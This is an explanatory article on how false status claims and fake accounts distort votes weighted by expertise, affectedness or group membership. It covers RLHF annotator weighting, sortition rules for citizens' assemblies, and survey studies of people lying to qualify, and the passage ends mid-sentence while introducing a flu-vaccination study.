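# False claims and fake accounts when votes are weighted by expertise, affectedness or group membership

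## Weights, claimed status and the ways to fake it

Many collective decisions use a rule to combine individual opinions, such as ballots, survey answers or jury scores, into one result. Social choice theory, a field shared by economists, political scientists and mathematicians, studies these rules, including which ones treat people equally and which reward dishonesty. Its classic cases are elections and committees. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because developers shape the behaviour of AI systems partly by collecting and merging human judgments.

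The main technique for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, also called labelers, compare two answers from a language model and pick the better one. The developer fits a scoring function to these choices and then trains the model to produce answers that score highly. When annotators disagree, fitting a single score settles the disagreement, so the developer is running a kind of vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under idealised conditions, the standard fitting method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. This eighteenth-century voting rule scores an answer by the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Each comparison counts equally, whoever made it.

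Counting everyone's input equally seems wrong for some questions. A pharmacist knows more than most people about drug interactions, and a patient has more to lose from bad advice about them. One remedy is to give such people more weight, where a person's weight is how much their input counts in the pooled result. For a yes-or-no question, let $x_i$ be 1 if person $i$ answers yes and 0 if no, and let $w_i$ be that person's weight. The weighted share of yes answers is $\sum_i w_i x_i / \sum_i w_i$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary share of yes answers.

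In an invented example, an AI developer asks 10,000 people, 200 of whom have the illness concerned, whether its chatbot should give detailed medication advice. It adopts whichever answer gets more than half of the total weight. The developer does no checks, so anyone who ticks the box next to "I have this illness" counts five times, and everyone else counts once. If all the patients tick the box and nobody else does, their share of the total weight rises from 2 percent to about 9 percent.

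The tick is a status claim, a participant's statement that they have the expertise, stake or group membership that earns extra weight. A participant who makes a false status claim is an impostor.

### Anonymity of a rule

Social choice theorists formalize equal weighting as anonymity. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) defines anonymity as the condition that the result never changes if two voters swap ballots before handing them in. *Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (Nehama, Todo and Yokoo, 2018) gives an equivalent definition, that the outcome depends on the ballots and not on who cast them. Most elections meet this condition physically, because officials gather the papers together before applying the rule and so lose track of who cast each one.

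When votes have unequal weights, swapping two voters' answers can change the totals. Suppose a patient's vote has a weight of five and a healthy participant's has a weight of one. If the patient votes yes, the healthy participant votes no, and they then swap answers, the yes side gets one unit of weight from the pair instead of five.

Whether a rule is anonymous doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the participants' names. When professors vote by raising their hands in a faculty meeting, everybody sees who wants what, yet the rule is anonymous because each hand counts once. The developer could run its poll without collecting names, and the fivefold weight would still make the rule non-anonymous. The research literature uses the word in both senses, sometimes within the same subfield. Applied to a rule, it refers only to the swap, but *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures*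 (2019) describes the internet as an "open and anonymous" environment, meaning that nobody can identify the users.

For claimed status, "ballot" in the definition has to mean the answer alone, without the ticked box. If it meant the whole form, two participants could swap forms without changing the total, and the developer's rule would technically pass the test. The problem is that the rule gives fivefold weight to anyone who ticks the box, whether or not they are ill.

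Most AI development uses anonymous rules by default. *REALM* (2026), a paper on training language models with annotators of uneven quality, reports that most pipelines take a majority vote over the labels before training and discard the record of who gave each label. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), describes how researchers who train neural networks to act as voting rules often build in anonymity deliberately, using architectures whose output stays the same when the voters are reordered. The review also remarks that machine learning systems often implement social choice rules without anyone examining the values behind them.

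Two groups of researchers have asked whether equal weighting is the right default. Conitzer and colleagues call this requirement, known as anonymity, standard in democratic settings, but point out that developers might have reason to violate it. Some evaluators have more experience or better ratings than others. Some have picked up their views from fellow evaluators, so their matching answers may not be independent. Ten accounts run by one person would be the extreme case. The researchers leave open whether AI developers should weight people unequally, calling it an important question for discussion.

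Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, are more doubtful about anonymity. They give two reasons why it is unclear, at first sight, whether the requirement is meaningful for AI systems. First, AI systems affect people to different degrees, so some people may deserve more consideration than others. Second, a developer can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody, since a system whose output never depends on anyone's input treats everyone alike.

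The case for unequal weights rests on people being affected unequally. Anonymity is too weak on its own, since a developer can satisfy it by ignoring everyone, but one can fix that by also requiring that input make a difference, while keeping the weights equal. Bachmann and colleagues go on to a further property, participation, which requires that voting never leave a person worse off than abstaining.

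They also suggest that developers may need to adjust the weights of different groups at each stage of building a system, from data collection to deployment. They think the public should set those weights democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that nobody can use a technical argument to override collective input. They leave institutions to identify the members of marginalised groups, and say that a formal framework cannot replace that work.

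### Three grounds for extra weight

Proposals to weight votes unequally base the weights on expertise, affectedness or group membership. People support weighting by expertise because those who know a subject well are more likely to be right about it. Affectedness, also called stake, is how much a decision changes a person's life. Supporters of weighting by affectedness feel that people with nothing at risk should not outvote those who must live with the result. Extra weight for members of an under-represented group has support because a small group with distinct needs can lose every vote when all votes count equally.

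Of the three grounds for weighting votes, AI researchers have gone furthest in putting expertise into practice. *REALM* replaces the usual training objective with one that accounts for each annotator's expertise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that gives annotators normalised reliability weights, measures how strongly the reliable ones agree on each comparison, and gives more weight in training to comparisons with strong agreement. Neither method relies on annotators to declare their own competence.

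What goes wrong when someone falsely claims a status also depends on why that status deserves extra weight. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and then the designers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence about some fact, and then their answers matter for their content. Or they may have authority because of who they are, and then their answers give the designers a reason to act even if the designers disagree.

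A developer who wants evidence about a difficult matter should put experts first, and may leave non-experts out. Coyne thinks a developer who wants authority needs a random or representative selection of the population, because the job alone gives an individual annotator no authority. Both models can lead to weighting by group membership. Coyne notes that if a majority and a minority of annotators have very different preferences, the evidence model and the authority model may each recommend a correction for the minority.

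This scheme has no separate model for affectedness. Affectedness seems closest to authority, because fairness arguably gives people a say over what happens to them. But affected people can also know things that others do not, as patients do about living with an illness.

A well-informed impostor does little damage if the extra weight was meant to collect good evidence, because the answer is about as good as a real expert's. But if the weight was meant to give patients a say, the impostor takes part of that say from them, however good the answer is. The fivefold weight in the medication poll could rest on any of the three grounds, and a developer who has not decided which one will find it hard to judge how much a false tick matters. Coyne recommends splitting such questions up. Accuracy of the chatbot's dosage information is a question of evidence, and pharmacists can give good evidence on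 it, but whether the chatbot should offer the information at all looks more like a matter for authority.

### Three kinds of false report

Participants can deceive a developer about what they want, about who they are, and about how many of them there are.

Social choice theorists have studied the first of these, lying about one's preferences, the longest. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three evaluators rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer takes the average, the result is 5. The evaluator whose honest rating is 3 can report 0 instead, which pulls the average down to 4, closer to what that person wants. If the developer takes the median (the middle rating), the same lie doesn't change the result, because the middle rating is still 6. Theorists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences.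 The median is strategyproof as long as each evaluator only wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest rating.

RLHF in its usual forms is not strategyproof. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an example of two labelers. Answer A has half a unit each of two qualities, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first quality and none of the second. One labeler cares only about the first quality, and the other cares only about the second. With honest reports, A has a total value of 1 against 0.75 for B, so a method that maximises total satisfaction picks A, and the first labeler gets 0.5. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second quality as much as they like the first, A's apparent total falls to 0.5. The method then picks B, and the first labeler gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

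In the worst case, a single lying labeler can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad for the group. But with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method, meaning one in which no labeler can gain by lying, will in some situations deliver at most $1/k$ of the welfare that the best policy would achieve. One proposed compromise estimates what each labeler values and takes the median across labelers for each quality, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. It assumes that training can adjust each quality independently of the others. Under that assumption, a labeler's possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each labeler supplies, provided those comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour well.

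The guarantee covers only lies about preferences. In the formal model the labelers are a fixed group, each with one set of comparisons, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that this group represents the population whose preferences matter. A person who has several accounts, or whose opinion gets extra weight because of a false description, violates the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem does not apply.

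The median of the three ratings, 3, 6 and 6, is 6. If the evaluator who favours a 3 opens two more accounts and enters the same honest rating from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median drops to 3. The evaluator could instead keep one account and falsely claim a status that counts five times. The rating of 3 then has five of the seven units of weight, so the weighted median is also 3. In both cases the evaluator gets the result they wanted from a strategyproof rule without misstating their opinion of the chatbot's answer, so a developer who screens for insincere ratings would find none.

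A sybil, a term from research on peer-to-peer computer networks, is an extra account controlled by someone who already takes part. A sybil attack uses such accounts to gain influence. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting again under other names, though authors differ on whether this covers any extra ballots or only identical ones. Nehama and colleagues define this property separately from strategyproofness. They explain that voting theorists came to it late because a central authority in most traditional elections can enforce one vote per person but cannot force anyone to vote sincerely. Online, people can easily create new identities. Work on strategyproof rules still often leaves the problem out. For example, *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (2026) lists participation under multiple identities among the stronger forms of manipulation outside its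 model.

In the medication poll, participants can gain only by lying about their identity, either by ticking the box falsely or by using extra accounts. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a deterministic rule which nobody can manipulate by misreporting preferences must either follow one fixed person or allow no more than two outcomes. The developer's question has two outcomes. A participant who wants the chatbot to give detailed advice can only hurt that cause by voting no, whatever the weights, so everyone has reason to answer the question honestly.

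False claims and fake accounts need separate remedies. If the developer made sure that every account belonged to a different person, healthy participants could still tick the box. If it asked for medical proof but did not tie each patient to one account, a real patient could vote twice at five times the normal weight. If the developer checks neither, one person can open extra accounts and tick the box on each, which multiplies the effects of the two lies.

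## Working out what a false claim gains

In the medication poll, a false tick raises a healthy participant's weight from one to five and carries no penalty. The damage depends on how many people lie and what they want. The poll is an invented example, and its figures assume that all 200 patients tick the box, that each person has one account, and that 5 percent of the 9,800 healthy participants tick it falsely. The 5 percent is a placeholder for a measured rate of lying.

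### The effect of 490 false ticks

Five percent of the 9,800 healthy participants is 490 people. Together with the 200 patients they make 690 claimants, so 71 percent of claimants do not have the illness. The proportion is this high because healthy participants outnumber patients 49 to 1. If half of all participants had the illness, the same rate of lying would produce 250 impostors among 5,250 claimants, or less than 5 percent.

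The 690 claimants have five units of weight each, or 3,450 units together, and the other 9,310 participants have one unit each, which makes 12,760 in total. Impostors hold 2,450 units, or 19.2 percent of the total, compared with 4.9 percent if all votes counted equally. Patients hold 1,000 units, or 7.8 percent, instead of the 9.3 percent they would have if nobody lied.

The same calculation works for any multiplier $m$. If a fraction $p$ of the participants belong to the group, and a fraction $c$ of all participants claim to belong, the genuine members' share of the weight is

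$$\frac{mp}{1+(m-1)c}.$$

The denominator is the average weight per participant. In the poll, $m$ is 5, $p$ is 0.02 and $c$ is 0.069. More lying raises $c$ and shrinks the patients' share. Because $c$ cannot exceed 1, their share cannot fall below $p$, which is what they would have under equal weights.

Each impostor has only about 0.04 percent of the total weight, so one person lying alone changes almost nothing. The combined effect of 490 impostors depends on their opinions. Suppose 80 percent of patients and 40 percent of healthy participants want the chatbot to give detailed medication advice. With equal weights, the yes side would get 40.8 percent. With fivefold weights and no lying, it would get 43.7 percent, so the weighting moves the result about three points towards the patients' view.

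Adding impostors whose views are ordinary, with 40 percent in favour, gives the yes side 43.1 percent. They cancel part of the patients' extra influence, but the result stays between the weighted result without impostors and the equal-weight result.

Impostors can change the result if they vote the same way. If all 490 want detailed advice, the yes side wins with 52.4 percent of the weighted vote, although it would have lost under equal weights, and under fivefold weights without false claims. In the weighted poll without false claims, the no side leads by 6,080 units to 4,720. Each false tick by a yes voter adds four units to the yes side, so 341 false ticks are enough to overcome the gap of 1,360. That is fewer than 9 percent of the healthy participants who already favour yes.

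If all 490 impostors oppose detailed advice, the yes side drops to 37.0 percent, lower than under equal weights. The weighting then moves the result away from what most patients want, even though patients still hold 7.8 percent of the weight, nearly four times their equal-weight share. A developer who tracked only the patients' share of the weight would miss this.

### A multiplier per person or a share per group

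The developer could reserve a fixed share of the total weight for people who tick the box, rather than multiply each claimant's vote. Suppose the claimants split 20 percent equally and everyone else splits the other 80 percent. If nobody lies, each patient counts about twelve times as much as each healthy participant.

The two systems respond very differently to the same 490 impostors. The table gives each group's percentage of the total weight.

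| Group | Fivefold weight, no lies | Fivefold weight, 490 lies | 20 percent share, no lies | 20 percent share, 490 lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 patients | 9.3 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| 490 impostors | 4.5 | 19.2 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| 9,310 others | 86.2 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 80.0 |

With a multiplier, false claims add weight to the total, so everyone else's share shrinks in proportion. The honest healthy participants hold most of the weight, so they lose the most, about 13 points, while the patients lose 1.4. With a fixed share, the patients have to split their 20 percent with the impostors, and they lose 14.2 points. The honest healthy participants gain four points, because 490 fewer people share the other 80 percent.

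The patients lose more under the fixed share partly because they start at 20 percent rather than 9.3 percent. But if the developer set the fixed share at 9.3 percent, to match the multiplier when everyone is honest, 490 impostors would still cut the patients' share to 2.7 percent.

The fixed share does limit impostors to 20 percent of the weight, however many there are, whereas a multiplier has no such limit. It also changes which campaigns are worth organising, because impostors shift the result most when they disagree with the group they pretend to join. With the opinions assumed above, the fixed-share result without impostors is 48.0 percent yes. If all 490 impostors favour yes, it rises only to 48.3 percent, because they mostly displace patients who also favour yes. If they all favour no, it falls to 38.3 percent.

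### Where free lying leads

The 5 percent rate was based on an assumed number of liars. Suppose instead that people lose nothing by lying, don't mind doing it, care only about how much their own vote counts, and know roughly how many others are making the claim.

With the fivefold multiplier, ticking the box beats leaving it blank, whatever anyone else does. So all 10,000 participants tick it, everyone has a weight of five, and the patients' share of the total weight returns to 2 percent.

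With the 20 percent share, each additional claim makes the next one less attractive. If $C$ people claim, each claimant has $0.2/C$ of the total weight and each non-claimant has $0.8/(10{,}000-C)$. Healthy people keep switching as long as claimants have more weight per head, so the switching stops when

$$\frac{0.2}{C}=\frac{0.8}{10{,}000-C},$$

which gives $C = 2{,}000$. At that point everyone has one ten-thousandth of the weight. The 200 patients make up a tenth of the claimants and hold a tenth of the reserved 20 percent, which is 2 percent. The other 1,800 claimants are impostors.

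The weighting achieves nothing in either case, but the fixed share stops working with far less lying. Under the fixed share, 1,800 impostors, or 18 percent of the healthy participants, would erase the patients' advantage. With that many impostors, the fivefold multiplier would still give the patients 5.6 percent of the weight. If people misjudge how many others are claiming, a fixed share can leave the patients with less weight than they would have under equal weighting. If 30 percent of the healthy participants ticked the box, the patients would have 1.3 percent of the weight.

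Real people may dislike lying, fear exposure or not care enough about the poll to lie, and any of these would stop the growth earlier. The limit case describes a system whose only protection is its participants' honesty, when the participants are no longer honest.

### Lotteries with quotas

Computer scientists have formally studied what people can gain from false claims in citizens' assemblies. A citizens' assembly is a panel of ordinary people who meet to study a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a lottery that usually has quotas for groups. They invite a random sample of the population, and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Each volunteer reports features such as age, education and opinion on the issue. An algorithm then draws a panel that satisfies the quotas.

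A volunteer's chance of a seat corresponds to weight here. A quota works like a fixed share, because everyone who claims to belong to a group competes for the same seats.

Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-member panel on climate policy. In the population, 20 percent are less concerned about climate change and 80 percent are more concerned, so the organisers reserve two seats for the less concerned and eight for the more concerned. But less concerned people volunteer less, and make up only four of the 100 volunteers. The numbers are based on a real selection task.

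A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats, and has a chance of 8/96, or about 8 percent. If the same person claims to be less concerned, they compete with four others for two seats, and their chance rises to 2/5, or 40 percent. The lie lowers the chances of the four honest members of the smaller group from 50 to 40 percent. It also raises the average number of seats held by more concerned people from eight to 8.4. Flanigan and colleagues define separate measures for how much liars improve their own chances, how much they reduce an outsider's chance, and how many seats they shift from one group to another.

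In this example, no selection rule can remove the incentive to lie if it fills both quotas and treats volunteers who report the same group alike. Any such rule must give members of scarce groups a higher chance of selection than members of plentiful ones, so people in plentiful groups gain by claiming to belong to scarce ones. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes near-equal chances as a core principle of sortition, but notes that a skewed pool makes exact equality mathematically impossible. Checking claims does not help in the climate example either, because organisers cannot verify an opinion.

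If all the volunteers cared only about getting a seat and lied freely, the climate panel would end up like the poll. More volunteers would falsely say they were less concerned until 20 of the 100 were saying so, and everyone would then have a 10 percent chance of a seat. The four people for whom the organisers reserved two seats would get 0.4 seats between them on average.

### Leximin and the indispensable liar

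Real assemblies set quotas on several features at once, and many different lotteries can satisfy them, so the choice of selection rule matters. A common choice is Leximin, which aims to be fair to each volunteer by making the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. *Can AI make democracy fairer*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, reports that organisations in countries including Denmark, Germany and the United States have used an open-source algorithm of this type to select more than 40 assemblies.

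Flanigan and colleagues prove that, in some pools, one lie can raise a volunteer's chance under Leximin from 0 to 1. The proof uses two features, and it is easiest to follow with invented numbers. A ten-member panel on some policy must contain five graduates and five non-graduates, and also five supporters of the policy and five sceptics. The pool has 1,000 volunteers:

- 800 graduates who support the policy
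- 100 graduates who are sceptical
- 100 non-graduates who support it
- no non-graduates who are sceptical

If everyone is honest, none of the 800 graduate supporters can get a seat. Seating one would use a graduate place and a supporter place, so a non-graduate sceptic would be needed to restore the balance, and there are none. Every valid panel therefore consists of five graduate sceptics and five non-graduate supporters.

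Now one graduate supporter claims to be a non-graduate sceptic. Any panel that includes the liar has room for one honest graduate supporter. The other 799 graduate supporters have the lowest chances in the pool, and seating the liar more often is the only way to raise them. Leximin therefore puts the liar on every panel, which gives each of the 799 a chance of about 0.13 percent.

If four graduate supporters tell the same lie, all four are certain to get seats, and each brings in another graduate supporter. The panel then has nine real graduates and nine real supporters, though the quotas are five of each. In a suitable pool, any coalition smaller than half the panel can guarantee seats for all its members. Enlarging the pool does not necessarily help, since the theorem covers pools of any size. Nash Welfare, a rule that maximises the product of everyone's chances, has the same weakness.

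The proof uses an extreme pool, but the weakness also appeared in data from eight real assemblies, whose pools ranged from 161 to 1,727 volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues calculated how much a single volunteer could gain by misreporting at most one feature. They simulated larger pools by copying all the volunteers several times. Under Leximin and Nash Welfare, a volunteer could still gain a lot as the pools grew.

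They also tried a cruder lie, in which the volunteer claims, for every feature, the value most underrepresented among volunteers. This requires no access to the algorithm, only a guess about which kinds of people rarely volunteer. It worked very well under Leximin in some pools, but in two of the eight it lowered the chances of nearly everyone who tried it. A combination of rare features helps only if the quotas make it useful.

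### Minimax and the people it leaves out

Leximin is vulnerable because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. Minimax does the reverse, and makes the highest chance in the pool as low as possible. Flanigan and colleagues studied a near-identical rule, as part of a family of rules that penalise departures from equal chances. With $n$ volunteers, $k$ seats and chances $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$, perfect equality would give everyone $k/n$. The rules minimise

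$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\pi_i-\frac{k}{n}\right|^p .$$

A larger $p$ gives more weight to the biggest departures. As $p$ approaches infinity, only the biggest one matters, and the rule behaves essentially like Minimax.

For a rule in this family, a liar's gain is at most a constant times $k/n^{1-1/p}$. With $p = 2$, halving this bound takes four times as many volunteers. In the limiting case, the bound is proportional to $k/n$, so halving it takes only twice as many. No rule can improve on the $k/n$ rate in general, because in pools like the climate example the gain under any rule is at least of order $k/n$. The guarantee holds even if a small fixed fraction of the pool lies together. It assumes that some sufficiently large groups in the pool could satisfy the quotas on their own, so that no liar is indispensable.

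The proof also uses simplified quotas, which require each group to get the right number of seats only on average, while most organisers set firm minimums and maximums. Flanigan and colleagues expect the rules to behave roughly the same way under firm quotas, though they warn that the worst cases could be much worse.

Minimax resists false claims by keeping the highest chance of selection down. It takes no account of low chances, so it can exclude honest volunteers altogether if that helps. In all eight real pools, the limiting rule left at least one volunteer with no chance of selection. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, prove that Minimax can exclude people even when nobody lies and every combination of features in the pool has many volunteers.

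### Goldilocks

Baharav and Flanigan propose a rule called Goldilocks, which penalises chances that are too high and chances that are too low. It minimises

$$\frac{\max(\pi)}{k/n}+\gamma\,\frac{k/n}{\min(\pi)},$$

where $\max(\pi)$ and $\min(\pi)$ are the highest and lowest chances in the pool. The first term measures how many times the average the luckiest volunteer gets, and the second measures how many times smaller than the average the unluckiest volunteer's chance is. The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them, and the researchers mostly use $\gamma = 1$. In the honest climate panel, the average chance is 10 percent, the highest is 50 percent and the lowest is 8.3 percent, so the score is 5 + 1.2 = 6.2. With only one feature and exact quotas, no rule could improve on it.

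The main theorem shows that if every combination of features present in the pool has plenty of volunteers, Goldilocks limits the gain of each liar in a coalition of $c$ to the order of $\sqrt{c}/n$ and keeps everyone's chance at or above the order of $1/(n\sqrt{c})$. Under Leximin, the gain can be of order $c/n$ in the worst case. Ignoring constant factors, 100 liars could each gain about $100/n$ under Leximin and $10/n$ under Goldilocks, and Goldilocks would guarantee everyone a chance of at least $1/(10n)$.

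Baharav and Flanigan also prove that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. If a rule guarantees every volunteer a chance of at least order $z$, there are pools in which liars can gain at least order $cz$. Leximin in effect sets $z$ near $1/n$, and Goldilocks sets it lower by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$. Goldilocks does this without needing the number of liars as an input, which organisers would not have.

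These bounds require demanding conditions. Every volunteer must be able to appear on at least one valid panel when everyone is honest. The smallest group of volunteers with identical features must also outnumber the seats on the panel by at least the number of liars. None of the eight real pools that Flanigan and colleagues tested meets the group-size condition. Each pool averages fewer than four volunteers per distinct combination of features, while the panels have at least 20 seats. The theorem explains why Goldilocks should do well in very large pools, but its performance in ordinary ones has to be tested.

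Baharav and Flanigan ran such tests on data from nine real panels. For each panel, they computed how high the lowest chance of selection could be and how low the highest chance could be, though each might require a different rule. Goldilocks came within 10 percent of both limits on seven panels. On the panel where it did worst, its lowest chance was 70 percent of the best possible and its highest was 1.38 times the best possible. Leximin's highest chance on that panel was 3.5 times the best possible.

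In four of the seven successes, the quotas gave at least one volunteer a chance of 1 under any rule, so every rule tied on the highest chance. Goldilocks still equalled the best possible lowest chance on those four panels, while Minimax's lowest chance was zero. On the five panels where the choice of rule could affect the highest chance, Goldilocks came within 10 percent on both measures in three.

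The researchers also simulated a liar who claims the most underrepresented value of every feature. They report detailed results for three panels, comparing Goldilocks with a close relative of Leximin that computes faster. In two of them, the liar gained far less under Goldilocks. In the third, the quotas again forced a chance of 1. When the researchers doubled the pool for that panel, the liar's gain dropped under Goldilocks but not under the Leximin-like rule.

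### Drawing evenly from all valid panels

*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, April 2026) proposes a different rule, MaxEntropy, which gives every valid panel the same probability. This makes the draw as random as the quotas allow (entropy is a measure of randomness). An organiser could in principle draw $k$ volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again until a draw satisfies them. That would take far too long, so de Azevedo and Gölz built a faster algorithm that gets the same result.

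A liar's gain under MaxEntropy is provably at most of order $k/n$, the best rate any rule can achieve. Unlike the proof for Minimax, this one covers firm quotas. It assumes richness, meaning that the pool contains groups that could together fill a valid panel, each with at least $k$ more people than a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the pool. The liars must also make up a smaller fraction of the pool than $\kappa$.

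A simple case shows why some such assumption is necessary. Suppose a panel needs nine urban members and one rural member, and only ten of the 1,000 volunteers are urban. A rural volunteer has a 1 in 990 chance of being selected. If that volunteer claims to be urban, they compete with ten others for nine seats, and their chance rises to 82 percent. Any rule that treats people with the same reported features alike has this problem.

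The bound also has a very large constant. The proof shows that no volunteer's chance exceeds $k/(\kappa^k n)$, and $\kappa^k$ shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. With 30 seats and $\kappa = 0.5$, the bound is below 100 percent only if the pool has more than 32 billion people. The true chances may be much lower, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a pool of a few hundred.

de Azevedo and Gölz could draw panels for 78 of 86 real selection tasks. On the 47 tasks where they could compare all the rules, the lowest chance in the pool averaged 3.4 percent under MaxEntropy, 8.0 percent under Leximin and 7.7 percent under Goldilocks. The highest chance averaged 91 percent under MaxEntropy, 98 percent under Leximin and 96 percent under Goldilocks. So MaxEntropy was somewhat better at restraining high chances and clearly worse at protecting low ones. Their reported experiments measure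 fairness and the make-up of the panels, and do not simulate liars.

The table compares the rules by applying each one's definition to the invented pool of graduates and supporters after one graduate supporter has lied, and then to a pool ten times as large with the same proportions.

| Rule | Liar's chance, pool of 1,000 | Each honest graduate supporter's chance, pool of 1,000 | Liar's chance, pool of 10,000 |
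|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.13% | 100% |
| MaxEntropy | 68% | 0.09% | 17% |
| Goldilocks | 28% | 0.04% | 9% |
| Minimax | 5% | 0.006% | 0.5% |

The pool is unusually favourable to liars. It violates one of the conditions for the Goldilocks theorem, because no valid panel can include the graduate supporters if everyone reports honestly. It does satisfy richness, and the liar's 68 percent chance under MaxEntropy shows that a guarantee about growth rates can mean little at realistic sizes. Rules that reduce the liar's chance of selection also reduce the chances of the honest people who depend on the liar for a seat.

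Organisers can also change the pool or the quotas. Flanigan and colleagues suggest recruiting more volunteers, targeting groups that rarely volunteer, or dropping quotas on the features where the pool is most skewed. In the climate example, a pool ten times as large with the same proportions would cut the liar's gain from 32 percentage points to about four. Targeted recruitment could remove the gain. If 20 of the 100 volunteers were truly less concerned, everyone would have a 10 percent chance of selection. A more concerned volunteer who claimed to be less concerned would then compete with 20 other people for two seats, and would have a slightly lower chance than by telling the truth.

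## Estimating how many people will claim falsely

The 5 percent rate of lying in the medication poll was an assumption. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers have measured false claims, usually by offering money to people who say they belong to some group. Their figures vary widely, partly because the researchers did not all measure the same thing.

### Why a low rate fills a small group

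Suppose a fraction $p$ of the participants belong to the group, and all of them say so. If a fraction $q$ of everyone else falsely claims to belong, impostors make up

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{p+q(1-p)}$$

of the claimants. They outnumber the real members once $q$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. In the poll, 2 percent of participants have the illness, so the tipping point is 2/98, or slightly more than 2 percent. This is why a 5 percent rate of lying made 71 percent of the claimants impostors. If only 20 of the 10,000 participants had the illness, one liar among every 500 healthy people would be enough to match them.

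With groups this small, honest mistakes matter too. If 1 percent of the healthy participants ticked the box by accident, those 98 people would make up a third of the claimants even if nobody lied.

Some studies report $q$, the rate of lying, and others report the share of impostors among the people who got in. A designer can carry only $q$ over to a new poll, because the share of impostors also depends on how rare the group is.

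### Screening questions on Mechanical Turk

Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers who recruit there often want one kind of person, such as smokers or dog owners, so they start with a screening question. People who give the qualifying answer go on to the paid survey, and the others are usually not paid.

*Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four studies on the site in which a substantial number of people misreported their demographics or possessions to get in. Some knew the requirement because the study stated it. Others worked it out after a study had turned them away, or guessed it from experience with similar studies. According to the paper's subtitle, most answers to the screening question are honest but most participants are impostors, which is what the formula above predicts for rare groups.

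*MTurk Character Misrepresentation* (Sharpe Wessling, Huber and Netzer, 2017) gives the most detailed numbers. The researchers asked a panel of 1,108 American workers about themselves, in surveys where the answers had no effect on pay. They later offered the panel more paid studies, each restricted to people with a particular characteristic. They counted a worker as an impostor if he or she claimed the characteristic after giving a different answer earlier. For four of the six requirements, they also asked the question without restricting the study, to see how often answers change when nobody has a reason to lie.

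In the table, all figures are percentages. The last column is a calculation from the first two.

| Requirement | Panel members who met it | Impostors among paid respondents | Changed answers with no restriction | Ineligible members' take-up, relative to eligible members' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a dog or a cat | 70 | 24 | not measured | 74 |
| Has a dog and a cat | 19 | 71 | not measured | 57 |
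| Owns a kayak | 7 | 83 | 4 | 37 |
| Is 50 or older | 13 | 43 | 0 | 11 |
| Was raised Catholic | 30 | 39 | 4 | 27 |
| Is female | 49 | 25 | 0 | 32 |

The gender test is the cleanest, because the researchers randomly assigned workers to a women-only version of the study or one open to everyone, and ran both at once. In the women-only version, 25 percent of the 141 paid respondents had changed their reported gender, compared with none of the 154 in the open version.

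The last column compares how often ineligible and eligible panel members completed a study. Panel members without a kayak, for example, were 37 percent as likely to complete the kayak study as those with one. If both groups were equally likely to see the offer and want the money, then 37 percent of the people without a kayak who saw the offer and wanted the money lied to get it.

Sharpe Wessling and colleagues use a different measure and conclude that between 49 and 89 percent of the people who could lie did so. They divide the share of impostors among respondents by the share of ineligible people in the panel. For kayaks, that is 83 percent divided by 93 percent, or 89 percent. This doesn't measure how many of the people who could lie did so, because it leaves out ineligible people who saw the requirement and stayed away. The kayak study had about 121 impostors, and roughly 930 panel members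 had no kayak, so about 13 percent of them are known to have lied. The rate among those who saw the offer could be well above 13 percent.

The kayak study had the largest share of impostors, but people lied at the highest rate about having a dog or a cat. Only 24 percent of respondents in the pet study were impostors, because most of the panel really had one of these pets.

On either measure, workers lied more about possessions than about age, gender or religious upbringing. Sharpe Wessling and colleagues suggest that claims about possessions are harder to disprove. An online form can't check whether someone has an illness any better than it can check whether they own a kayak, so the rate of false claims in the medication poll may be closer to the rates in the upper half of the table. This is a guess based on only six requirements.

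Some people who lie to qualify for a study try more than once. When the same researchers sought regular customers of burger restaurants, 1,754 workers passed a three-question screener, 149 of them after several attempts. Another 100 tried repeatedly and never passed. In an earlier pair of studies, one for smokers over 50 and the other for athletes under 35, 17 percent of the respondents in the first had also taken part in the second.

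### A randomised test with flu vaccinations

Mechanical Turk workers answer surveys for a living, so they may lie more than other people. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility*, Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues (2019) instead ran an experiment with members of a panel built to represent American adults. A survey company invited 3,829 of them, and 2,275 took part.

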